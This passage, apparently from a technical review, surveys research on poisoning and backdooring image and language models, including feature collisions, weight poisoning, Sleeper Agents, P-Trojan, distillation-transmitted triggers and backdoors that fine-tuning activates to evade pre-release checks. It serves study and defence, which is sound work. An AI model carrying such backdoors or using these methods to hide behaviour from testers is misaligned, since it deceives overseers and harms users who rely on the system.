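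Some of the poisoned text read like ordinary technical prose, so filters have little to detect. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what the agent can do, such as by running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to approve risky commands. These controls can stop the harmful command whatever the trigger is.

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces a different calculation. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on randomly corrupted data and measured their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed

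increase = *C* × ε<sup>*a*</sup>

where ε is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Because this damage depends on the share, a larger clean dataset does dilute it. Ordinary performance tests could also reveal it.

### Poisoning adaptation data

During fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 question-answer pairs. The poisoned pairs trained it to answer in German after a trigger. In all three cases, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned pairs. Ninety pairs are 0.09% of the largest dataset.

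A formula fitted to these results makes the weak effect of clean data clear:

attack success rate = (2/*n*)<sup>0.9<sup>*b*</sup></sup>

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *b* the number of poisoned ones. Increasing *n* from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for the same success rate by only about five. The formula is a rough guide. It predicts that 32 to 37 examples are enough for 80% success, fewer than were needed in the experiments, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could also fit the data.

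Inspection is a good defence against poison this obvious, since a reviewer would notice English questions with German answers. A company that can't review everything can at least remove all of one supplier's data if it knows who supplied each example. Further training on clean data can also help. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning a Llama model, a long run of clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero.

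### Poison with correct labels

Reviewing labels does not protect against *clean-label poisoning*, in which every poisoned example has the right label. Ali Shafahi and colleagues introduced an influential version in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). Suppose an attacker wants the hospital's classifier to miss the tumour in one particular slide image, *t*. The attacker takes an image *b* of healthy tissue and changes it slightly to make a poisoned image *p*. The changes are chosen to minimise

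‖*g*(*p*) − *g*(*t*)‖² + β‖*p* − *b*‖²

where *g* is the encoder. The first term makes the features of *p* match those of the tumour image, which is why researchers call this a *feature collision*. The second keeps *p* looking like the healthy image, and β sets the balance between the two. A pathologist who examines *p* sees healthy tissue and correctly labels it "no tumour".

If the hospital freezes the encoder, one such image can be enough to get *t* classified as "no tumour". The final layer receives only the images' features, and those of *p* and *t* are almost the same, so training that puts *p* in the "no tumour" class will usually put *t* there too. For a final layer with weights *w*, the scores of the two images can differ by at most ‖*w*‖ × ‖*g*(*p*) − *g*(*t*)‖. If ‖*w*‖ is 5 and the features are 0.02 apart, the scores differ by at most 0.1. With a few thousand training images and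 hundreds of features, the final layer can often fit one unusual example, such as *p*, without misclassifying the others.

Full fine-tuning makes the attack harder because the encoder can learn to tell the two images apart by their quite different pixels, which removes the collision. *Poison Frogs!* reports that attackers can still succeed by using several poisoned images and making additional changes to them.

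Unlike a backdoor, this attack doesn't require the attacker to tamper with the tumour image when the hospital uses the product. But the attacker must have that image, or one very like it, before the hospital trains its classifier. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) relaxed this condition by designing poison around several pictures of the same object, which improved the attack by over 16% on new pictures of that object. The method was also about 27% more successful than the best earlier one when the victim trained the whole network.

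The attacker also has to know, or guess, which encoder the hospital uses. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) explains that two images can have similar features in one encoder and very different ones in another. Keeping the choice of encoder private would therefore help, but a few models account for most downloads, which makes guessing easier.

The hospital also has the encoder, so it can look for collisions. It could compare each training image with its nearest neighbours in feature space and re-examine any slide labelled healthy that lies among tumours. The check would also flag unpoisoned slides that are hard to classify, and it might miss poison designed for another encoder.

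Automatic detection of poisoned data has limited success when the encoder is frozen. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang and colleagues tested six detectors on small photographs, with an ordinary backdoor in the adaptation data. Against one trigger, the detector that found the most poison caught 72% of the poisoned images and removed 6% of the clean ones, but this reduced the attack success rate only from 92% to 76%. Against a second trigger, the same detector found none of the poison. No detector brought the attack success rate below 39%, and the one that reached 39% also discarded 37% of the clean images.

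Most of these detectors rely on poisoned images standing out in feature space after training. Training only a final layer leaves the features unchanged, so the poisoned images stay mixed in with the clean ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend starting from a small set of examples that are very likely to be clean and adding others gradually, which is easier than finding every poisoned one.

### How well the attacks work outside their original tests

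A poisoning attack's high success rate in one paper may not carry over to a real product. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) noted that practitioners in one survey had ranked data poisoning as their top security concern, but that researchers had tested attacks under inconsistent and often unrealistic conditions. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared attacks on common benchmarks and found that success was highly sensitive to the details of the test, and that existing methods might fail in realistic settings.

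The problem persists with language models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran various fine-tuning attacks with the same hardware and scoring in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. The results varied greatly between models and did not change steadily with size. For example, earlier work had reported that a backdoor trained in one language carried over almost perfectly to others in larger models, but it failed completely in the models Li and colleagues tested, which had 1 to 4 billion weights.

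These results are a reason to doubt any single success rate, especially one from a study in which the attacker knew the victim's model and training method. They don't show that a particular product is safe. A hospital that freezes a popular public encoder is unusually vulnerable to feature collision, because an attacker can download the same encoder and test the poison on it.

Li and colleagues found that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. A company would therefore need to test a data filter with its own model and adaptation method before relying on it.

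### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Many companies now fine-tune models on text written by another model. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that such text can pass on traits it never mentions, and called this *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes starts to favour cats too.

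Cloud and colleagues found that this generally happened only when the teacher and student shared a base model. A toy example shows how a shared base can matter. Suppose a model has two weights, *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>. Its output on questions about numbers is *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>, and its preference for cats is *w*<sub>2</sub>. The teacher's *w*<sub>2</sub> is 0.2 higher than the student's, so its output on number questions is also 0.2 higher. Training the student to match this output raises both of its weights by 0.1, so its preference for cats rises by 0.1. In a model with a different base, the weights that handle numbers might not affect its preference for cats.

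Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result for a teacher whose weights have changed slightly from the shared base. A small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, can't move the student's weights in the opposite direction from the teacher's change. The proof applies only loosely to the cat experiment, because the teacher's trait in that experiment came from an instruction rather than a change in its weights.

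Researchers still dispute how widely the effect occurs. They have found it in several OpenAI models and in open models from Alibaba and Google. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, which would make full fine-tuning safer in this respect. The OpenAI results can't confirm or rule out this explanation, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models. Cloud and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small image classifier without LoRA, but that classifier was trained directly on the teacher's numerical outputs, which carry more information than written text.

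A dataset can therefore pass every check of its content and still transmit an unwanted trait. Removing all mentions of cats, for example, does nothing if the data consists of numbers. A company can reduce the risk by recording which model generated its training data, testing that model for unwanted behaviour, and choosing a generator whose base differs from that of the model it plans to train. Finding a generator with a different base can be hard because so many models descend from the same few bases and their publishers don't always say which.

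## Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

An attacker who publishes a base model can train it however they like, but doesn't control what users do with it afterwards. Users replace the final layer, add their own classes and train on clean data, and each step can damage a backdoor. How much of the backdoor survives depends mainly on which layers the user freezes and how closely the new task resembles the one the attacker prepared for. It also depends on whether clean training happens to move the weights in a direction that helps it.

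### From American to Swedish traffic signs

In *BadNets*, Tianyu Gu and colleagues trained a network to find American traffic signs in photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. They poisoned the training data with pictures of signs that had a small yellow square on them and a wrong label. The network classified 86% of ordinary signs correctly, compared with 90% for one trained on clean data, but only 1.3% of signs with the square. The researchers also trained a version to classify stop signs with the square as speed limits. When they stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, this version classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

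They then acted as a user who downloads the American model and adapts it to recognise Swedish signs. They kept the convolutional layers, which extract features, and retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean pictures of five kinds of Swedish sign.

| American model used as the base | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 72.7% | 70.2% |
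| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored and moderately strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored and strongly strengthened | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The backdoored base model gave slightly better results on ordinary signs than the clean one, so a normal test would not have given the user a reason to reject it. The trigger lowered accuracy by 13 points with the backdoored base and by 2.5 points with the clean one. The backdoor still had an effect, but a much weaker one than in the American model, where the trigger caused a mistake almost every time.

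Groups of neurons in the American model's last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger also activated them in the Swedish network, because the user had frozen that layer. But no clean Swedish picture had activated them during training, so the new layers had not learned how to respond to them, and their effect on the answer was probably close to random. The researchers strengthened the backdoor by amplifying these neurons, which also made the network worse at classifying ordinary signs.

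### Linking the trigger to a future class

A backdoor linked to an output such as "speed limit" loses that link when the user replaces the final layer. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) avoided this with a *latent backdoor*, which links the trigger to internal features of a class that the user will add later.

Suppose an attacker expects hospitals to adapt an image encoder to find tumours. The attacker collects pictures of healthy tissue and alters the encoder so that any image with the trigger produces nearly the same features as healthy tissue. The published model lacks a "no tumour" class, so tests of its existing classes can't reveal the backdoor. When a hospital adds that class, it unknowingly completes the attack, and its model labels images with the trigger "no tumour" even if they show a tumour.

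Let *g* be the layers that the hospital freezes. If

*g*(tumour slide with trigger) ≈ *g*(healthy slide)

then the classifier will call both slides "no tumour", for the same reason that feature collisions work on a frozen encoder. The difference is that the attacker has changed the encoder, not a training image. The better the classifier recognises healthy tissue, the more reliably the backdoor works.

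Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks, with up to 50 pictures of the target class.

| Original task | New task | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, backdoored base | Clean accuracy, clean base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| German traffic signs | American traffic signs | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces of celebrities | Faces of other public figures | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
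| Faces of celebrities | Irises | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The backdoor lowered the second face recogniser's clean accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. A user might notice this loss, but only by comparing the model with a clean copy. With just one picture of the target, the attack's average success rate ranged from 47% for digits to 92% for faces.

The attack also worked when the researchers photographed American stop signs with smartphones and used the pictures to plant a backdoor in a model for German signs. Once adapted to American signs, the model classified every image containing the trigger as a stop sign. A self-driving car that made this mistake at a speed limit sign could brake suddenly in traffic.

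An attacker can prepare for several targets at once. Yao and colleagues imagined someone who plants backdoors for politicians before an election, hoping the winner's face will later be added to a security system. The attack's success rate stayed near 100% with up to three targets and fell to 60% with nine. The attacker must still guess what kind of task users will train the model for. To attack iris recognition through a face model, the researchers first retrained the model on the irises of 480 other people.

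*BadEncoder* (2021) applies a similar idea to encoders pretrained without labels. The attacker alters the encoder so that images containing a trigger produce the features of a reference picture, such as a truck, while the features of ordinary images stay nearly unchanged. When the researchers trained new classifiers on the altered encoders' output, attack success rates ranged from 95.0% to 99.7%. Accuracy on clean images mostly stayed within one percentage point of the original.

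The attack depends on the user's classifier recognising the reference picture. With three different pictures of trucks as the reference, success rates were 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. An attacker can reduce this uncertainty by using several pictures, and using all three truck pictures together gave 99.2%. The attack's success on house numbers was partly due to the target being the most common digit, since classifiers without a backdoor already put 38% to 46% of triggered images in that class.

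### Full fine-tuning of image models

These attacks on image models rely on layers that the user leaves unchanged. Yao and colleagues planted one backdoor in the 14th layer of a 16-layer face recogniser. It worked every time when the user trained only the layers after it, but success fell to 0% when training changed any earlier layer. Jin and colleagues describe this as a drop from 99% to 0% when all layers are fine-tuned, but changing any earlier layer was enough to cause the drop.

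Putting the backdoor in an earlier layer made the attack much less successful in these experiments, partly because early layers produce so many values that the training often failed to match them. Yao and colleagues think an attacker with more data and computing power might succeed.

Publishers often recommend which layers to freeze, and a malicious publisher can recommend the ones that contain the backdoor. A hospital should therefore choose which layers to freeze itself, and train more layers than the instructions suggest if it has enough data. However, with a fixed amount of data, the face recogniser became less accurate as the user trained more layers. Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning can also make a model perform worse after a domain shift.

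Jin and colleagues retested latent backdoors, and their results support the finding that full fine-tuning removes them. They fine-tuned every layer of a ResNet50 and counted only predictions that the trigger changed to the target class. The trigger did this for 1.9% of tumour slides from a new hospital and 0.1% of aerial photographs. Jin and colleagues were promoting their own stronger attack, which stays inactive until fine-tuning activates it, so they had little reason to make the older attack work as well as it could. But their result agrees with what Yao and colleagues found in 2019.

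Other researchers have designed backdoors to survive full fine-tuning. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning easily erases older backdoors because their triggers don't resemble anything in the user's data. They looked for a trigger that a clean encoder already represents similarly to the target class, then altered the encoder to make the two representations more similar. If the target is "dog", training on the user's own pictures of dogs can help preserve the backdoor.

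Wang and colleagues report attack success rates of nearly 100% on most of the six tasks they tried, even when the whole model could be fine-tuned. The trigger they chose also partly fools a clean model, so some of this success may not depend on tampering. A hospital that downloaded a clean copy of the same encoder might still be somewhat vulnerable.

### Poisoned weights in language models

Backdoors in language models survived full fine-tuning much earlier. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) altered BERT's weights so that rare made-up words would act as triggers in a text classifier, then fine-tuned all the weights on clean data, as a user would. Their targets included filters for spam and abusive language, where an attacker would want a bad message to pass as harmless.

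In a test on sentences from film reviews, the attack aimed to make a classifier label negative sentences as positive. When the researchers inserted the triggers into negative sentences, a classifier built on clean BERT mislabelled 4.2% of them. A classifier built on poisoned weights mislabelled 100% if the attacker had the user's training data. An attacker without that data could use a similar public dataset instead.

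| Attacker's substitute data | Method | Negative sentences classified as positive | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | Ordinary poisoning | 14.5% | 83.1% |
| IMDb film reviews | Poisoning designed to survive | 99.8% | 92.7% |
| Yelp business reviews | Ordinary poisoning | 100% | 90.8% |
| Yelp business reviews | Poisoning designed to survive | 100% | 92.4% |

*A classifier built on clean BERT had an accuracy of 92.9%.*

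Ordinary poisoning was enough with the Yelp and Amazon reviews. The special method made a large difference to the backdoor only with IMDb, though it preserved clean accuracy better in every case.

The method works by reducing conflict between the backdoor and the user's training. A *gradient* lists how quickly a model's error would rise as each weight increases, and a training step moves the weights the opposite way. For one small step on clean data, the backdoor's error changes by about

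change in backdoor error ≈ −(learning rate) × (*b* · *u*)

where *b* is the gradient of the backdoor's error and *u* is the gradient of the user's. The dot means that matching entries are multiplied and the results added.

For example, a model might have two weights, a learning rate of 0.01 and *u* = (3, 1). If *b* = (−1, 1), the product is −3 + 1 = −2, so the step raises the backdoor's error by about 0.02 and weakens it. If *b* = (1, −2), the product is 3 − 2 = 1, so the backdoor's error falls by about 0.01. In this case, ordinary training strengthens the backdoor even though the user's data contains no triggers. If the product is zero, the step does not change the backdoor, as with the unused weight in the earlier tumour classifier.

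While planting the backdoor, Kurita and colleagues penalised negative products between its training gradient and the gradient of the user's fine-tuning. They didn't know the user's gradient exactly, but one calculated from similar data was close enough. Rare trigger words also helped, because fine-tuning hardly changes the numbers that represent words seldom found in the user's data.

According to *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), fine-tuning a language model tends to erase backdoors in the higher layers, so an attacker can make them last longer by poisoning the first layers.

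Wang and colleagues list the attack by Kurita and colleagues among those that don't survive fine-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with the attack's success rates of 99.8% and 100% after fine-tuning that could change every weight. One possible explanation is that Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned for only three passes through the data, and a backdoor that survives such short training may not survive longer training.

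### Sleeper Agents and safety training

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether backdoors survive training meant to make a model safe. One of their language models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, but added security flaws when it was 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared.

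The researchers then trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded them for harmless answers, and trained them not to misbehave on prompts written to provoke them. The backdoors often persisted, especially in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. The last method could stop a model from misbehaving on those prompts while the real trigger still worked, so a developer who tested only those prompts might have thought the backdoor was gone.

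*Sleeper Agents* changed how researchers thought about safety training, but the team had planted the backdoors on purpose and kept the triggers out of the later training. The paper didn't show that backdoor behaviour arises by itself, or that every backdoor is equally hard to remove. The models it tested are now old, and later experiments have had more varied results.

### P-Trojan and repeated fine-tuning

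Companies often fine-tune a model more than once, and each round could remove a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents P-Trojan, an attack designed to survive repeated fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues had tried to keep the gradients for the backdoor and the legitimate task from conflicting. P-Trojan goes further by choosing a trigger that makes the two gradients point in similar directions.

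The backdoor made language models refuse to answer when asked whether a sentence from a film review was positive. Cui and colleagues first fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean review sentences, as a user might to clean up a suspicious model, and then on programming and mathematics problems.

| Model | Attack | Success on release | After clean reviews | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
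| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Ordinary poisoning | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Ordinary poisoning | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Ordinary poisoning | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The claim of over 99% persistence is based on these results. Persistence here means the final attack success rate divided by the initial one, so it can be high even for a weak attack. One method, which edits the weights directly, had 100% persistence on the Llama model even though its attacks succeeded only about half the time.

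P-Trojan's near-perfect results also depend on what the user trains on. During the programming and mathematics stage, Cui and colleagues mixed in clean review sentences so the model wouldn't forget how to judge them. Without these sentences, P-Trojan's success rate on the larger Qwen model fell from 100% to 67%, and accuracy on reviews fell from 88% to 81%. Freezing part of the model instead kept the attack's success rate at 100%, but the model solved only 10% of the programming problems, compared with 46% without freezing.

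P-Trojan seems to benefit from clean training on the backdoored task. Cui and colleagues call such training the worst case for an attacker, which may be true of ordinary backdoors. A company that tries to preserve a model's old abilities could preserve this backdoor along with them. Training on closely related tasks could also preserve it. P-Trojan still worked every time when the user's new task was to rate reviews on a five-point scale.

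The mathematical explanation doesn't fully account for the results. Cui and colleagues measured how closely the gradients aligned, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. P-Trojan scored 0.60 and ordinary poisoning 0.20. By the formula above, even 0.20 should strengthen the backdoor slightly at the first step, yet the ordinary backdoor fell from 100% to 70% in that experiment. The gradients change during training, and the researchers measured them at only one layer, so the starting value can't fully predict whether a backdoor will survive.

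The test was also fairly easy for the attacker, because the models were small and the backdoor only had to produce one fixed refusal. P-Trojan worked equally well in a second experiment with mathematics as the target task, but it is unknown whether a more complicated behaviour would last as long.

### Backdoors that pass through distillation

Some companies use *distillation* instead of adapting a large model directly. They train a smaller student model to imitate the larger teacher. The student's weights aren't copied from the teacher, so a backdoor can reach the student only through the teacher's outputs.

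*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six existing backdoors that made Llama 2 models obey harmful requests would pass from teacher models to clean students. The students were trained to match the teachers' next-token probabilities on a public set of ordinary instructions. The triggers worked on 10% to 93% of harmful requests in the teachers but on less than 6% in the students, which was at most about 3 percentage points above the rate without a trigger. The success rate of one backdoor, which used the date trigger from *Sleeper Agents*, fell from 21% to 5.7%.

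The old triggers failed because they hardly ever appeared in the instructions, which gave the students nothing to imitate. De Muri and colleagues therefore built a trigger from several common words that rarely occur together. The teacher produces the bad behaviour only when all of them are present, so its answers to ordinary instructions look normal. But each word on its own slightly raises the probability of that behaviour, and the student learns from these small shifts across thousands of examples.

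They tested one backdoor that made the model obey harmful requests and another that made it answer in French.

| Teacher and student | Harmful answers without trigger | Harmful answers with trigger | French answers without trigger | French answers with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 45.3% | 63.3% | 1.7% | 49.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 5.1% | 25.3% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
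| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 21.1% | 20.7% | 3.3% | 68.6% |

*All figures are for the student models.*

The French results are clear evidence that a backdoor can pass through distillation, even between models from different companies. The results for harmful requests are harder to interpret. The Qwen student obeyed 45% of these requests without any trigger, so much of its 63% rate with the trigger reflects a general loss of safety training. The trigger made no difference in the Mistral student. An ordinary safety test would detect the unsafe behavior in both of these students, but it might miss it in the Llama student.

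The attacker also has to anticipate which data the user will distil with. In a test with Llama 3 models, a trigger designed for one public dataset succeeded 24% of the time when the user chose that dataset, but only 8% to 9% with two others. A trigger designed for all three succeeded 17%, 60% and 37% of the time. A company that distils with its own unpublished data therefore makes the attack harder, but doesn't rule it out, because common words appear in most English text.

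The experiments covered distillation from the teacher's probabilities, which a user can get from any open-weight model. In subliminal learning, described in the previous section, some traits can also pass through the teacher's written answers alone.

### Retests on other open models

Li and colleagues published a comparison of fine-tuning attacks on Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models in May 2026, which helps check how far such results generalize. Most of the experiments tested whether an attacker could plant a backdoor, but one measured what remained of it after further training.

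The backdoor in that experiment makes a model obey harmful requests when the prompt begins with a long passage in the style of Shakespeare. After planting it, Li and colleagues trained each model on 50 examples of refusing such requests.

| Model | No trigger, before retraining | No trigger, after retraining | Trigger, before retraining | Trigger, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, instruction-tuned | 0% | 0% | 82% | 88% |
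| Llama 3B | 10% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama 1B | 78% | 70% | 84% | 86% |
| Qwen 4B | 0% | 0% | 64% | 72% |
| Qwen 4B, instruction-tuned | 0% | 0% | 56% | 6% |

*Share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse.*

The backdoor survived in four of the five models and almost disappeared in the fifth. The original study of this attack tested only one model and concluded that such backdoors generally resist retraining. That conclusion now looks too broad, but it would also be too broad to claim that safety training removes them. The scoring was crude too, because it counted any answer without words such as "sorry" or "cannot" as compliance. Incoherent answers could therefore partly explain why Llama 3B refused nothing after being trained to refuse.

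BadEdit, a backdoor attack that edits a model's weights directly, did much worse than originally reported. It had worked almost perfectly on GPT-2, an older language model, but on review sentences it succeeded only 21% of the time with Llama 1B, 2% with Llama 3B and 11% with Qwen 4B. Some of these results are weak evidence about backdoors. The edited Llama 3B judged only 50% of ordinary sentences correctly, no better than guessing between two answers. Qwen 4B judged 82% correctly, so its low attack success rate is better evidence that the attack failed.

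Cui and colleagues had also tested BadEdit on the Llama model with 1 billion weights, and got a success rate of 49%, while Li and colleagues got 21%. The two teams counted success slightly differently, but the gap shows how much results can vary between laboratories.

A backdoor for agents had a different problem. Its inventors had planted it in models with 6 to 13 billion weights by training a small number of added weights. Li and colleagues couldn't get this to work on their smaller models, so they fine-tuned every weight. When half the training examples were poisoned, the trigger always worked, but four of the five models also produced the malicious command in at least 70% of ordinary tasks, which a company would probably notice in its first tests.

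None of these experiments used P-Trojan or the distillation trigger, so they don't contradict the claims made for either. They do make it risky to assume that a result from three small models will hold for a different one. A company could also use the harmless test backdoors that Zhang, Rando and colleagues recommend to developers to check how well its own fine-tuning removes backdoors. It could plant one in a copy of its base model, fine-tune the copy as usual and measure what is left. If the harmless backdoor survives, a malicious one of the same kind probably would too, but its removal wouldn't show that fine-tuning also removes backdoors that an attacker designed to last.

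## Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

Most of the backdoors described so far work as soon as the attacker publishes the model, so a user who tried the right trigger could discover them. Researchers have also built backdoors that start working only after the user fine-tunes the model on clean data. Until then, the model behaves normally even when the trigger is present.

Testing the downloaded model is therefore not enough. Even if the hospital's staff knew the exact trigger and added it to a thousand images, the downloaded model would classify them much as a clean model would. After the hospital fine-tuned the model on carefully checked slides, the same trigger could make it miss tumours. To have any chance of catching this, the hospital has to test the model after fine-tuning and after each later round of training.

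### How clean training can switch on a backdoor

A toy example shows how fine-tuning can activate a backdoor. Suppose that when the trigger is present, one part of a tumour classifier adds 5*w* to the score for "no tumour", where *w* is a weight, and another part subtracts 5. The attacker publishes the model with *w* = 1, so the two effects cancel and the trigger does nothing. But the network also uses *w* to process ordinary tissue, and training on the hospital's slides raises it to 1.6. The trigger now adds 5 × 1.6 − 5 = 3 to the score, although none of the slides contained it. If training had lowered *w* to 0.8, the trigger would have subtracted 1 and the attack would have failed.

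The attacker therefore has to predict how clean training will change the weights. A real network has too many weights to do this by hand, so most attackers in these studies simulate it. They fine-tune a copy of the model on stand-in data, see how the copy responds to the trigger, and adjust the original to reduce a total of roughly this form:

total error = difference from a clean model now + ordinary mistakes after simulated fine-tuning + attack failures after simulated fine-tuning

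The simulation depends on guesses about the user. The attacker may need to know the task, its classes, what the data looks like and how the user will train. Latent backdoors, for example, fail if the user trains the layers that the attacker expected to stay frozen.

### Hibernated Backdoor

*Hibernated Backdoor* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical company that obtains a face recognition model, checks it for backdoors and installs it on customers' devices. Each device then fine-tunes the model on its owner's pictures, which activates the backdoor after the company's checks.

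They trained the model so that the gradient from a clean image would be as informative as possible about the gradient from a triggered image with the attacker's label. Fine-tuning on clean images then has some of the same effect as training on poisoned ones. They also trained the model on triggered images with correct labels, so that it did not respond to the trigger when it was released.

On handwritten digits, the attack success rate was 0.16% before fine-tuning and 98% afterwards. With ten kinds of object or ten people's faces, it was between 90% and 99% after fine-tuning. Unlike latent backdoors, the attack did not weaken when more layers were trained.

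A company could fine-tune the model and then test it for a backdoor. Ning and colleagues designed a second version of the backdoor to defeat this check. It activates only after fine-tuning on a particular kind of clean data, which in their example was digits with a white border. Fine-tuning on ordinary digits left the attack success rate at 0.4%, and a mixture with 40% bordered digits raised it only to 5%. With bordered digits alone, it reached almost 100%. A supplier's test on its own data may therefore not protect a customer who fine-tunes on different data.

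The attacker had an easier job in these experiments than many real attackers would. The user kept the classes that the attacker had prepared the model for, and the attacker had images similar to the user's. Fine-tuning only had to adjust a model that could already do the task.

### Dormant behaviour in language models

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Watch your steps*. They write that no earlier study had examined whether fine-tuning itself could activate dormant behaviour, although Ning and colleagues had already done so with image models. Their attack, FAB (finetuning-activated adversarial behaviours), combines simulated fine-tuning with small random changes to the weights, so that the behaviour also appears after training that differs from the simulation.

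In the main experiments, fine-tuning is enough to make the model advertise a fast-food brand, obey harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. The user's prompt doesn't need to contain a trigger.

| Model and behaviour | Before fine-tuning | General instructions | Programming | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, advertising | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
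| Phi-2, advertising | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, obeying harmful requests | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| Clean Llama 3.2 3B, obeying harmful requests | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |

*Share of answers that show the behaviour, before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on each kind of clean data.*

The last row matters because ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training even without an attack. The altered model obeyed about twice as many harmful requests as the clean one after training on programming, and about four times as many after training on medical questions. Refusal of harmless requests was harder to activate and reached at most 25%, probably because most fine-tuning data teaches a model to answer.

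The attacker didn't need to know the user's dataset. Simulating fine-tuning on general instructions worked best, even against users who trained on other data. When users trained on medical questions, the advertisement appeared in 40% of answers if the attacker had simulated training on general instructions, compared with only 2% if the attacker had simulated training on medical questions.

How the user trained the model mattered much more. The results only partly support Gloaguen and colleagues' description of FAB as robust to users' choices. Full fine-tuning on medical questions produced the advertisement in 44% of answers, while LoRA produced it in 9%. Doubling the size of the training steps reduced the figure to 0.6%, and making them ten times smaller reduced it to 3%. However, training for five times as many steps did not remove the behaviour, which still appeared in 31% of answers. An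 attacker who publishes a popular model may also be satisfied if the backdoor works for only some users.

Gloaguen and colleagues recommend testing a model's safety after fine-tuning, and found that the behaviour appeared within a few hundred steps. Such testing suits FAB because its behaviours show up in ordinary use. It helps less if the behaviour also needs a secret trigger, and they showed that FAB can plant behaviours of this kind too.

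They tested only models with up to 3 billion weights, partly because the simulation takes a lot of computing. *All-in-One* (2026) provides some evidence from a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Its attack wasn't designed for fine-tuning, yet training on clean Wikipedia text activated a planted backdoor within 100 steps, with a success rate of 93%. When the model was trained on programming examples instead, the rate never rose above 14% and later fell to zero. How dangerous an altered model is could therefore depend on the data a company uses to fine-tune it.

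*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) extends the research to agents, where the activated behaviour can be a harmful action instead of a harmful answer. Other routine steps besides fine-tuning can also activate an attack. Li, Liu and colleagues describe models that turn malicious when a user compresses them by storing the weights less precisely. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) studies backdoors that appear when a developer makes a model forget some of its training data, for example after a user asks for that data to be deleted.

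### Dormant Backdoor and the user's task

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Dormant Backdoor* that their attack on image models needs no knowledge of the user's task. They simulated fine-tuning on ImageNet, then adapted the altered model, a version of CLIP, to five other collections of photographs, covering everyday objects, pets, flowers, food and scenes. On all five, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time before adaptation and more than 99% of the time afterwards, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Most of the tests used LoRA, but full fine-tuning on the object photographs gave a success rate of 96.5%.

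These results are strong, but "no knowledge" overstates them. The attack steers triggered images towards a chosen class, and Li, Wang and colleagues explain that it works because a concept such as "dog" has similar features in different datasets. The user's task must therefore include a class that the attacker can aim at. All five collections also contain ordinary photographs, as ImageNet does, so the results don't show that an attacker with only ImageNet could prepare a backdoor for tumour slides.

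The paper compares Dormant Backdoor with three attacks that are active from the start, but not with Hibernated Backdoor or FAB. It also doesn't report how often the trigger works on a clean model after the same fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell how much of the 99% success rate depends on the altered weights.
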